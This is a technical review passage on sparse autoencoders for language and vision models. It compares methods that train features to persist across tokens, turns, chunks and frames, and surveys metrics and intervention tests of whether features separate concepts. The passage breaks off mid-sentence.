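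## Training features to persist across neighbouring tokens

A paraphrase loss needs pairs of texts with the same meaning, which someone has to write and check. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla et al.) instead uses pairs of adjacent tokens, which ordinary text already contains. It trains features to stay active from one token to the next, on the assumption that such features represent meaning. But a document's language, format and style also persist across tokens, so the features may represent those instead.

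### The Temporal SAE

Bhalla and colleagues assume that each activation vector combines two kinds of information. High-level information, such as the topic, changes slowly, while low-level information, such as grammar, changes with almost every token. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, but a feature for plural nouns should fire only on words like "plants". They also assume that high-level information is enough to approximately reconstruct the vector.

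The first 20% of the Temporal SAE's features are high-level and the other 80% are low-level. The nested loss of a Matryoshka SAE trains the high-level features to reconstruct the input on their own, which encourages the low-level features to learn the rest.

A contrastive loss then makes the high-level features persist. Each training batch contains $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens, shuffled so that they come from many texts. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level activations on the later token of pair $i$, $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ those on the earlier token, and $s$ the cosine similarity. The loss is

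$$\mathcal{L}_{contr} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(j)})}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\log\frac{e^{s(z_t^{(j)},\,z_{t-1}^{(j)})}}{\sum_{i} e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(j)})}}.$$

The first sum is small when each token resembles its own predecessor more than it resembles the other predecessors in the batch. The second sum makes the same comparison in the other direction, from each predecessor to the later tokens.

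The loss includes the other samples because a penalty on the distance between $z_t$ and $z_{t-1}$ alone would be zero for constant features. Under the contrastive loss, constant features make every similarity equal to 1, so with four pairs each sum is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If each token matches its predecessor perfectly and shares no features with the other samples, each sum falls to $\log\big((e+3)/e\big) \approx 0.74$.

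Bhalla and colleagues also trained an SAE with only the distance penalty. Its high-level features still varied, changing more between neighbouring tokens than those of the Temporal SAE, and more of the dictionary stayed alive, presumably because the SAE still had to reconstruct its inputs. But the features were less informative, and a probe's accuracy at identifying a text's topic fell by 7 percentage points.

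### Reconstruction, smoothness and probes

The main experiments use layer 8 of Pythia-160m, a small language model, and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. All the SAEs have about 16,000 features, with an average of 20 active per token. Bhalla and colleagues measure smoothness by taking each active feature's largest change between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's activation vector. Lower values mean smoother features.

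| Model and SAE | Variance explained | Change, all features | Change, high-level | Change, low-level | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Temporal | 94% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Pythia, Matryoshka | 95% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 95% | 0.13 | | | 0.85 |
| Gemma, Temporal | 75% | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | 75% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
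| Gemma, BatchTopK | 76% | 0.13 | | | 0.83 |

The Temporal SAE reconstructs its inputs almost as well as the others. Its dictionary as a whole is hardly any smoother, so the loss seems mainly to have sorted slow features into one group and fast features into the other. The size of this effect depends on the measure. The measure in the table makes a feature look smoother if its activations are smaller. Two other measures avoid this by comparing fast fluctuations with slow ones. On the wavelet-based measure, the Temporal SAE's high-level features scored 3.85, compared with 7.94 for the Matryoshka SAE's. On the Fourier-based measure, the scores were 0.75 and 0.77.

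The new loss did not reduce absorption. The mean absorption score was 0.24 for the Temporal SAE and 0.22 for the Matryoshka SAE. Bhalla and colleagues also say that the Temporal SAE has fewer split features, but their figures show slightly more (2.19 compared with 1.96). Both differences are small relative to the variation between individual results.

To find out what information the features contain, Bhalla and colleagues trained probes on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The probes predicted the subject, the particular question and each token's part of speech from the last 20 tokens of each question. The Temporal SAE did clearly better than both baselines on subject and question, and about as well on part of speech. The pattern was the same on Wikipedia and on a collection of web pages.

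The test of disentanglement for the Temporal SAE repeats the probes on each group of features separately. The high-level group contained more information about subject and question, while the probes could identify parts of speech from the low-level group alone. In a Matryoshka SAE with the same 20/80 division, nearly all the information was in the first group. However, an appendix reports that the Temporal SAE's grammatical information was spread equally between its two groups, so they differed mainly in their information about subject and question.

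This test compares groups of thousands of features, so it can't show whether individual concepts are separate. It also reads the features without changing them. A second experiment strengthened 30 features, one at a time, while Gemma wrote text. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, graded whether the text contained the intended concept and whether it was coherent. The Temporal SAE had a better trade-off between the two than the Matryoshka SAEs. At high strength, its feature for medical case reports still produced a readable case report, while the closest Matryoshka feature produced a string of repeated digits. The grades did not cover side effects on other concepts.

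### Whether persistent features represent meaning

The contrastive loss rewards any feature that helps match a token to its predecessor among tokens from other texts, whether or not the feature represents meaning. Any property that changes slowly within a text and differs between texts can provide such a feature. If a batch contains one French text, a feature for French can match its tokens regardless of the text's subject. Comparing tokens with those from other texts therefore rules out constant features, but the loss still rewards features for language, document format or an author's style.

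The MMLU probes show that the loss captures some meaning. The questions are all in English and multiple-choice, so a feature for language or broad format could not identify the subject. Subtler differences might still help, since a maths question contains more symbols than a history question. But these are unlikely to explain the whole improvement, especially since it also appeared on Wikipedia.

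Other results suggest that the features capture more than topic. Bhalla and colleagues varied the training on Pythia and measured the accuracy of probes that use five features. The table gives the change from the standard Temporal SAE, in percentage points.

| Change to training | Subject | Particular question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a random earlier token, fewer than 25 positions back | −2 | +11 | −10 |
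| Make 50% of features high-level | +2 | +9 | −8 |
| Make 10% of features high-level | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Use only the distance penalty | −7 | −10 | +1 |

Matching with a more distant token made features last longer, but the subject became slightly harder to identify from them and the particular question much easier. If persistence mainly reflected topic, the subject should have become easier to identify. The extra information is not necessarily style, because a feature for photosynthesis would also distinguish one biology question from others.

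Bhalla and colleagues also applied the Temporal SAE to Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people chose the better of two responses by an AI assistant. They looked for features that were more active on the rejected responses. Some matched harmful content, such as "crime and malicious activities", but others had labels such as "legal and formal language", "quotes and speech" and "transition words and phrases". Bhalla and colleagues traced the latter to a bias in the data. Rejected responses averaged 49 tokens, compared with 38 for chosen ones, because people often preferred a short, irrelevant reply to a long, harmful one. This is a useful discovery about the dataset, but it depended on features for register and form, some of which may belong to the low-level group.

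Another demonstration joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, a Wikipedia article about *Animal Farm* and a maths question. The most active features changed clearly at the boundaries between texts. However, the texts differ in genre and style as well as subject, so the changes could reflect any of these. A better test would keep the subject constant while changing the language or format, and then do the reverse.

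### Averaging over a conversational turn

A feature can represent something about a whole passage without staying active throughout it. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) reports that conceptual features in ordinary SAEs often fire at scattered positions. A feature for sarcasm, for example, might fire on only a few telling words. The Temporal SAE's loss discourages this pattern, because each time a feature switches on or off, the feature activations of neighbouring tokens become less similar.

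Der and colleagues instead average the activation vectors over a whole turn in a conversation and train an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the result. Details that vary from word to word partly cancel out, while anything that recurs remains, even if it never occurs on two tokens in a row. Their SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct has 32,768 features, with 128 active per turn. It can't describe individual tokens. Its squared error on them was 1.8 times the size of the signal, so reconstructing every vector as zero would have been more accurate.

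In one example, the assistant wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. One feature in the turn-averaged SAE was labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The ordinary SAE had active features for digits and arithmetic but none for the error. Der and colleagues picked this example to illustrate the contrast, but they also ran a larger comparison on 2,000 turns. A language model judged which of two lists of feature descriptions described each turn more completely, and the turn-averaged list won 88% of its comparisons.

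The ordinary SAE did better when the judge had to use the descriptions to pick the right turn from ten. With each ordinary feature ranked by its strongest activation, the judge was right 95% of the time, compared with 74% for the turn-averaged features. The coverage result may also partly reflect how the language model wrote the descriptions. It used whole turns to describe turn-averaged features, but used the individual tokens with the strongest activations to describe ordinary features. This would tend to make the descriptions of turn-averaged features broader even if the features were no better.

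Many of the turn-averaged features describe form, such as "Structured outlines with Roman numeral hierarchical sections". Der and colleagues want such features because they aim to describe a response's style and persona as well as its topic. Averaging does not require features to stay active across neighbouring tokens, but it also does not separate meaning from other recurring properties.

They also trained a nested version, in which half the features must reconstruct the turn's average and the full set must reconstruct each token. This resembles the Temporal SAE, but replaces the contrastive loss with reconstruction of the average. The nested version's error on individual tokens was 0.167, only slightly above the ordinary SAE's 0.162. But its descriptions covered turns less completely, winning only 31.5% of comparisons.

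### Chunks of text

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the Temporal SAE with SAEs trained on the average activation vectors of document chunks, each 32 to 512 tokens long. The Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs a chunk's average, the Cross-Chunk SAE uses it to predict the neighbouring chunk's average, and the Joint-Chunk SAE does both. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so the input average can't contain information copied from the chunk being predicted. All the SAEs, including the Temporal one, use layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and have 65,536 features.

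Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from each SAE and asked a language model whether each feature's strongest examples shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. In Mean-Chunk, 34.8% of features passed, compared with 16.8% in the Temporal SAE and 17.2% in BatchTopK. The contrastive loss therefore did not make conceptual features more common in the dictionary overall. But it acts on only a fifth of the features, so an improvement within that group could be hard to detect in a sample of the whole dictionary.

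A retrieval test used the SAE's features to match a chunk with another from the same document, among 749 candidates. The two chunks shared few words. The right chunk was in the top five 77.0% of the time for Cross-Chunk and 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the better of the two token-level methods. Chunks of one document share a language, a format and often an author, even when they have few words in common. The test, which Wang and colleagues describe as a test of meaning, can therefore reward the same properties as the contrastive loss.

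A test on reasoning comes closer to separating meaning from wording. For each of five kinds of reasoning, such as planning or backtracking (revising a choice after an obstacle), Wang and colleagues chose from each SAE one feature that seemed to detect it. They then tested these features on new passages that either kept the reasoning but removed cue words such as "wait", or kept the cue words but removed the reasoning. The score averages the share of the first kind that a feature detects and the share of the second kind that it ignores. A feature that fired equally often on both would score 50%.

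The Temporal SAE scored 25.9%, meaning its features fired on passages with only the cue words about 48 percentage points more often than on passages with only the reasoning. BatchTopK scored 46.6%, and three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59% and 64%. Mean-Chunk detected 66% of passages with backtracking but no cue words, while both token-level methods detected under 5%. The Temporal SAE had the highest detection rate on the original passages, though, where reasoning and cue words could occur together.

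These figures probably exaggerate the token-level methods' weakness, because the passages without reasoning were designed to include words that had activated the BatchTopK and Temporal features, while the passages with reasoning left such words out. Even so, the result is strong evidence that a loss on neighbouring tokens does not by itself make a feature independent of particular words.

### Video

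In video, neighbouring frames can take the place of neighbouring tokens. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) trained TopK SAEs on clips of people handling objects, using the activations of DINOv2, an image model, for small patches of each frame. The contrastive loss trains the SAE to match each patch with the patch at the same position in the next frame, rather than with other patches from the same clip or other clips.

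Persistence was measured as the correlation between a feature's activations in consecutive frames. A linear classifier was also trained to recognise the action in each clip. The last two rows of the table add the 20/80 nested division.

| Representation | Variance explained | Persistence | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 activations | | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard SAE | 45.4% | 0.277 | 19.1% |
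| Contrastive | 32.0% | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Contrastive, nested | 33.4% | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| Contrastive, nested, tuned for persistence | 28.1% | 0.462 | 20.0% |

The standard SAE made the representation much less stable, probably because a slight change between frames can alter which features make the top $k$. The contrastive loss restored some stability but harmed reconstruction far more than it did in text. Increasing its weight raised persistence further and made reconstruction worse. Reconstruction may have suffered more in video because the basic video loss applies to every feature, while the Temporal SAE's loss applies to only a fifth of its features.

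Smoothing a standard SAE's activations over time was not a good substitute for training features to persist. Dokme and Vishwanath say that smoothing improves persistence, but at best it rose only from 0.277 to 0.280, and action accuracy fell to 7.1%.

How much the contrastive loss helps also depends on the model and the data. At the eighth of DINOv2's twelve layers, it reduced action accuracy from 11.3% to 2.4%. It barely changed accuracy on VideoMAE, a model already trained on video. On a second dataset, with more camera movement, it raised accuracy from 28.3% to 30.5%, still below the 33.3% for DINOv2's own activations. When a camera moves, the same position in the next frame may show a different object, so the loss trains features to respond similarly to unrelated objects.

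### Rotations and other known symmetries

Neighbouring tokens and frames only suggest which changes are irrelevant, but for some data we can state the changes exactly. If the orientation of an image doesn't matter, the irrelevant changes are rotations, and we can generate every rotated version. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, built SAEs for this case. They used synthetic images with a shape in each quarter and rotated them by multiples of 90°. They studied two small networks that compress and reconstruct these images.

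An ordinary SAE might need four features for one shape, one for each orientation. Erdogan and Lucic avoid this by training the SAE to reconstruct the activation vector of the unrotated image whichever rotation it receives. Let $\psi(x)$ be the network's activation vector for image $x$, $g^p x$ the image after $p$ quarter turns, and $E$ and $D$ the SAE's encoder and decoder. The SAE minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{inv} = E_{x,p}\,\big\|\psi(x) - D\big(E(\psi(g^p x))\big)\big\|_2^2.$$

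This loss needs no contrast with other samples, because constant features could not reconstruct the vectors of different images.

The features no longer contain the rotation, so a separate matrix $M$ restores it. Training adjusts $M$ so that applying it $p$ times to $\psi(x)$ gives $\psi(g^p x)$. One matrix explained 98.7% of the variance in the rotated activation vectors. Leaving the vectors unchanged would have explained 5% in one network and 49% in the other.

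Erdogan and Lucic then trained probes to answer 180 yes-or-no questions about the images. The new SAE's features worked better than those of ordinary SAEs for detecting whether a shape was present, which does not depend on rotation. In some settings, they worked as well as or better than the network's own activations. They were worse for position and orientation, as we would expect from features trained to ignore rotation.

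After $M$ restored the rotation, probes on the new SAE's reconstructions did better than probes on ordinary SAEs' reconstructions for every kind of question, although probes on an ordinary SAE with a more powerful encoder did equally well when 32 features were active. Part of this advantage may come from knowing how far the image was turned, which is needed to apply $M$ the right number of times. The new SAE also had a worse trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Erdogan and Lucic have not yet shown that one matrix would work as well in a large model or for a larger set of transformations.

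## Testing whether features separate concepts

The steering experiment with the Temporal SAE showed that a feature could bring its own concept into a text, but it did not measure the effect on other concepts. To detect such side effects, researchers need inputs that are each labeled for several concepts. Some tests only compare the features with these labels, and an SAE that does well on them can still do badly on tests that change a feature and look for unwanted effects.

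### Scores that compare features with labels

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely single features follow single concepts. For each concept $z_j$, we find the feature $f_{i(j)}$ whose activation correlates most strongly with it, and then average over the $K$ concepts:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \big|\rho(f_{i(j)}, z_j)\big|$$

An MCC of 1 means that every concept has a feature that tracks it perfectly, apart from scale and sign. Some versions also require a different feature for each concept.

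*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) shows that a high MCC can mislead when the concepts are correlated. Suppose two concepts vary equally, and a feature responds to one at full strength and to the other at half strength. Its correlation with the stronger concept is 0.89 if the concepts are uncorrelated and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, although the feature is equally mixed in both cases.

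A large dictionary also has many chances to match a concept by luck. With $m$ noise features and $n$ samples, the best correlation is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$. In one test by Joshi and colleagues, noise had an MCC of 0.83 when there were twice as many samples as features. They therefore distrust MCC when there are fewer than ten samples per feature. This rule seems too strict for large dictionaries, since their formula gives a chance level of only about 0.14 for 16,384 features and 1,000 samples. We can avoid most of the problem by choosing the features on one set of inputs and measuring the correlations on another.

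MCC can also be too low when several features share a concept, because no single feature follows the concept closely. In a constructed example, MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as more features shared each concept, even though the features together still contained all the information.

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, use separate scores that help to locate such problems. We train a classifier to predict each concept from all the features and record the importance $M_{ij}$ of feature $i$ for predicting concept $j$. To calculate the disentanglement of feature $i$, we rescale its importances so that they add up to 1, which gives $P_{ij}$, and then compute

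$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}.$$

Suppose a feature's importances for four concepts are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. With logarithms to base 4, the sum is about −0.42, so the disentanglement is about 0.58. The score ranges from 0, for a feature that matters equally for all four concepts, to 1, for a feature that matters for only one. It drops quickly from 1 when even a little of the importance is spread over other concepts.

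Completeness applies the same formula to a concept instead of a feature. It is 1 if one feature carries all the importance for that concept and 0 if every feature carries the same amount. The base of the logarithm is now the number of features, which makes the score lenient in a large dictionary. With 4,096 features, completeness is 0.72 for a concept that ten features share equally and 0.5 for one that 64 share equally.

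Informativeness is how accurately a classifier can predict the concept from all the features together. Explicitness is high if a very simple classifier predicts the concept as well as a powerful one. Size, the S in DCI-ES, is the number of units in the representation.

Despite its name, the disentanglement score measures whether each feature has one meaning, counting only the labelled concepts. A feature that responds to both science and Los Angeles would score 1 if the labels covered science but not cities.

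### Tests that change features

*RAVEL* (2024) tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. Suppose some SAE features seem to represent a city's country. We run the model on Tokyo, copy the values of these features into a run on Paris, and prompt the model about Paris. It should now place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The cause score is the share of attempts that change the chosen attribute correctly, and the isolation score is the share that leave the other attributes alone. The disentanglement score is the average of the two. An intervention that did nothing would have an isolation score of 1 and a cause score of 0, so its disentanglement score would be 0.5.

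The original experiments compared five families of methods on the language model Llama2-7B. The best was a version of distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to find the directions that control each attribute. An SAE learns its features without such labels.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces two tests that delete features and measure the effect on classifiers. One of them, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading cue. For example, if all the doctors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women, it may use gender to predict profession. The test then deletes the features most associated with gender. Suppose the biased classifier is right 60% of the time on balanced data, and an unbiased one is right 90% of the time. If the deletion raises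 the biased classifier to 75%, it closes half the gap and scores 0.5. The test builds on SHIFT, a procedure in which a person judges which features are irrelevant, but uses a language model instead of a person.

Targeted probe perturbation uses a set of related classes, such as professions, with a probe for each. We delete the features that matter most to one probe and compare how much accuracy that probe and the others lose. If the nurse probe loses 40 percentage points and the other probes lose 10 on average, the score is the difference, 0.3. A high score means that we can remove the features for one profession while leaving the others mostly intact. Both tests measure what classifiers can find in the altered activation vectors, whereas *RAVEL* measures the language model's answers.

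The removal method also affects the result. Silencing a unit completely also removes whatever else that unit represents. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) instead weakens a feature only when its activation has a strength typical of the target concept. On all but one dataset, this disturbed the model's general text prediction less than the alternatives did. The paper also found that SAE features allowed more selective removal than the model's own neurons.

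The best dictionary size may differ between reading concepts and removing them. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) extracts concepts from a language model without training an SAE. For reading, a merged dictionary of 16,000 concepts did as well as an SAE, while the full catalogue of 422,645 was slightly worse. For targeted probe perturbation, the full catalogue matched the SAE once the researchers deleted enough of its entries together.

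### How reliable the tests are

*SAEBench* (2025) collects these three intervention tests into a public suite. The suite also includes sparse probing, automated interpretation, unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), absorption and basic measures such as reconstruction error. Researchers often use it to compare new SAE designs, so errors in its tests can affect which design they choose.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fail basic checks. When each test deleted 500 features, the scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would mean, if the scores were valid, that training makes an SAE worse. With ten deleted features, the spurious correlation removal score still fell during the training of two of the four SAEs. On artificial data with known features, the same test ranked a perfect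 dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues had reported that their tests distinguish between SAE designs, but a test can do so consistently and still rank the designs in the wrong order.

Both tests are also noisy. Chanin repeated each evaluation five times on one Gemma Scope SAE. With 50 deleted features, targeted probe perturbation had an average score of 0.094, and the scores from two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable.

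The disentanglement score from *RAVEL*, which averages the cause and isolation scores, was much steadier. Its mean was 0.706, and differences as small as 0.004 were reliable. The cause score varied far more, so differences below 0.075 were unreliable. If isolation had stayed constant, the disentanglement score would have varied half as much as cause. It varied only about a twentieth as much, so cause and isolation must have moved in opposite directions. The repeated runs therefore seem to have reached different compromises between changing the target and protecting everything else. A researcher who needs reliable control should look at both cause and isolation. Chanin could not check this benchmark on the artificial data because it needs a real language model.

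The most reliable test in the audit was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets. It measures feature activations without changing them, so it cannot replace an intervention test.

### Four concepts at once

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, read and changed the features of the same SAEs. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with labels for four concepts:

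- voice, which is active or passive
- tense, which is present or past
- sentiment, which is positive, neutral or negative
- domain, which is news, science, fantasy or other

For example, a sentence about a brilliant scientist who celebrates remarkable findings is active, present-tense, positive and scientific. Mueller and colleagues could set the correlation between "positive" and "scientific" in the training data by including more sentences that were both. The test sentences had no such correlation, and the researchers chose the features for MCC on the training sentences, so their MCC largely avoids the two sources of inflation described above.

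They trained several types of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, including ReLU SAEs, TopK SAEs, SpADE and the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE). SpADE activates features by distance and can represent concepts that no flat boundary separates. The SSAE learns from the differences between pairs of activation vectors. The comparisons also included public SAEs trained on ordinary text, and linear probes that learned each concept from labels.

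The probes had a clearly higher MCC than the SAEs until the training correlation reached about 0.9. Among the SAEs, SSAE and TopK did best overall, and SSAE's score did not drop even when positive sentiment and science were completely correlated in training. The public SAEs did about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences. These results favour a probe when the concepts are known in advance and labels are available.

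The DCI-ES scores help explain why the SAEs had a lower MCC. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every type of SAE, but completeness was low. Most features therefore responded to only one of the four concepts, while each concept involved many features. Some of the high disentanglement could come from the size of the dictionaries. Joshi and colleagues found that the disentanglement score of a deliberately mixed representation rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the representation grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of concepts. However, the models' raw activation vectors also have far more entries than there are concepts, and their disentanglement was lower, so dictionary size is unlikely to explain the whole result.

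Mueller and colleagues trained k-sparse probes with different values of $k$ to find out how many features it takes to capture a concept. Performance typically levelled off at around ten features. For ReLU SAEs, it did not begin to level off between 10 and 50. But these SAEs were barely sparse, with about half of their features active on a typical input, so this result is weak evidence about the sparse dictionaries that researchers normally use.

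### Steering one feature at a time

High disentanglement suggests that changing a feature should affect only its own concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the feature that correlated best with each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation on the training data. They kept the part of the activation vector that the SAE could not reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors would not affect the result. They used probes on the model's final layer to measure how the log-odds of each concept value changed. For a probability $p$, the log-odds are $\log(p/(1-p))$.

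Let $S_{ij}$ be the change in value $j$ when we steer the feature for value $i$. Selectivity compares a feature's intended effect with its side effects, and independence compares the effect of a concept's own feature with the effects of other features on that concept:

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ji}|}$$

The sums cover only the values of the other three concepts. Suppose a science feature raises the log-odds of science by 2 and changes the log-odds of each of the seven values of voice, tense and sentiment by 0.5. Its selectivity is $2/3.5 \approx 0.57$. Both scores can exceed 1, and higher scores are better. The table gives the mean score, followed by the best individual score in brackets.

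| SAE and training correlation | Pythia, independence | Pythia, selectivity | Gemma, independence | Gemma, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU, 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK, 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK, 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
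| SSAE, 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE, 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

The features generally raised their own concepts, but they also changed others. In every row, an average feature's side effects added up to more than its intended effect. Each sum includes seven to nine values, so a selectivity of 0.45, the mean for TopK on Gemma at low correlation, corresponds to side effects that are each about a quarter to a third as large as the intended effect. Side effects of this size are still too large for someone who wants to change only the domain of a text.

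The reading scores also did not predict which SAE would be easiest to control. SSAE matched or beat TopK on MCC in most comparisons, but its mean selectivity was lower than TopK's in all four pairs of results in the table. Higher correlation in the training data had no consistent effect on steering. It made TopK features less selective on Pythia and more selective on Gemma.

### Effects that add up without being separate

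Side effects might occur because features interact, so that changing one alters what another does. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two features separately, adding the effects, and comparing the sum with the effect of steering both together. They call the features disjoint if the sum matches the combined effect. The sums predicted the combined effects with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE.

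Features can pass this test even if each one changes several concepts, as in this invented example:

| Change made | Log-odds of science | Log-odds of positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the science feature | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Steer the positive feature | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Steer both | +2.5 | +3.0 |

The combined effects are exactly the sums of the separate effects, so the features do not interact. But we cannot use either feature to change only its own concept.

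If the later layers respond roughly linearly to a change, the effects of any two added vectors will add up, whatever their directions. Even two copies of the same feature would pass this test. The result is therefore better evidence about the later layers than about the features. Mueller and colleagues infer that most pairs of features operate in separate subspaces, but additive effects are not enough to show this. They also conclude, correctly, that a lack of interaction does not show that features control separate concepts. The result is still useful for control, because if side effects add up predictably, one could in principle choose a second change that cancels the side effects of the first.

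### Possible objections

Steering only the best feature may be an unfair test if a concept normally involves about ten. Also steering the other nine might strengthen the intended effect or cancel some side effects, and either would raise selectivity. Mueller and colleagues did not steer such groups, so their results apply to the common practice of steering a single feature. But low completeness alone should weaken the effect on the target concept, not cause effects on unrelated ones.

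Mueller and colleagues may also have picked the wrong feature. Earlier work by Arad and colleagues found that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with features chosen by gradient attribution, which multiplies a feature's activation by the final probe's sensitivity to it. These features had much larger effects but slightly lower selectivity and independence.

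The steering was also extreme, at five times the highest activation in the training data. Such a large change may produce activation vectors unlike any that the model or the final probes have processed before. The probes were accurate on ordinary sentences, and each was at chance on the other concepts, but they may not remain accurate after steering. If the model's response is linear, as the additive effects suggest, a smaller change would have the same selectivity, but selectivity was measured only at this strength.

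The most serious objection is that the language model may connect the concepts. If scientific text is usually neutral in tone, a model might assign lower probability to positive words whenever the domain changes to science. Even a perfect science feature would then affect sentiment by the final layer. The country test has a similar problem, since changing the model's output for Paris's country to Japan might reasonably change its output for the continent to Asia.

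To tell whether side effects come from a faulty feature or from the model's own connections between concepts, we could replace the activation vector of one sentence with that of another that differs only in domain. If sentiment changes by the same amount as under steering, the SAE feature is not the cause. Mueller and colleagues did not make this comparison, and they report no steering results for directions learned from labels. They show that steering these features has side effects, but not how many a better feature could avoid.

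### Comparing edits with real examples

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses this kind of comparison on a narrower task. GPT-2 Small reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul threw a ball to" and should continue with "Anna". Researchers already know a good deal about how the model does this. Three attributes matter: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

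Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary by averaging. The feature for Anna as the recipient, for example, is the average activation vector over sentences in which she is the recipient, minus the average over all sentences. To change the recipient from Anna to Mary in an activation vector $a$, they compute

$$a' = a - u_{\text{Anna}} + u_{\text{Mary}}.$$

They then compare the model's next word with the word it produces when they insert the real activation vector from the same sentence with "Mary" in place of "Anna". Edit accuracy is the share of cases in which the two words match, so any effect that really changing the name would have on the model's next word counts as correct.

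For an SAE, the corresponding edit removes one active feature and adds one from the target sentence. Makelov and colleagues chose these features in two ways. In the first, they picked the features whose swap brought the activation vector closest to the target, regardless of their meaning. In the second, they used labels to pick the features with the highest F1 scores for the old and new attribute values.

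They also measured how much of the original reconstruction each edit removed, because edits could be perfect even if the dictionary had a separate feature for every combination of names and order. Each edit would then replace the whole reconstruction.

Among SAEs trained on the task's own sentences, TopK and gated SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary in how well they controlled the model. (A gated SAE decides whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is.) They did best when features were chosen without using labels. ReLU SAEs gave markedly worse control, and changing more of their features helped only slightly. They had still preserved the information the model needed for the task, since GPT-2 performed well when their reconstructions replaced its activations.

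The conditions favoured the SAEs. The TopK SAEs had exactly three active features per activation vector, matching the three attributes, and were trained only on sentences of this kind. ReLU SAEs trained on ordinary web text gave even less control over the model than those trained on the task. The experiment therefore shows that an SAE can separate attributes that the model uses, but not that a general-purpose SAE normally will.

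### Features that track a concept but have no effect

A feature can also follow a concept closely but have no visible effect on the model. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on artificial languages with known rules. One consists of arithmetic expressions in which the operator comes before its arguments, so a model has to track how many expressions are still missing. Another is a simple fragment of English.

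In the arithmetic model, a TopK SAE had a feature that fired exactly when one more expression was needed. Menon and colleagues set this feature to zero, to its largest observed value, and to the negative of that value while the model completed unfinished sequences. If the model relied on the feature as a counter, these changes should have altered how many expressions it added. In the examples they report, the number never changed. For instance, when a sequence needed eight more expressions, the model added eight under all three settings.

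They found the same problem in the English model. One feature fired only on adjectives, but changing it had almost no effect on the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences. The model may use other features that contain the same information, or it may read it from a different direction. A feature can therefore match a label almost perfectly without giving control over the model's output.

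Menon and colleagues then added a loss intended to give features predictable effects. Let $l_1$ and $l_2$ be the feature activations for two similar tokens in a sequence, and let $g(l)$ be the model's output scores when it continues from the SAE's reconstruction. For a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the loss penalises the difference

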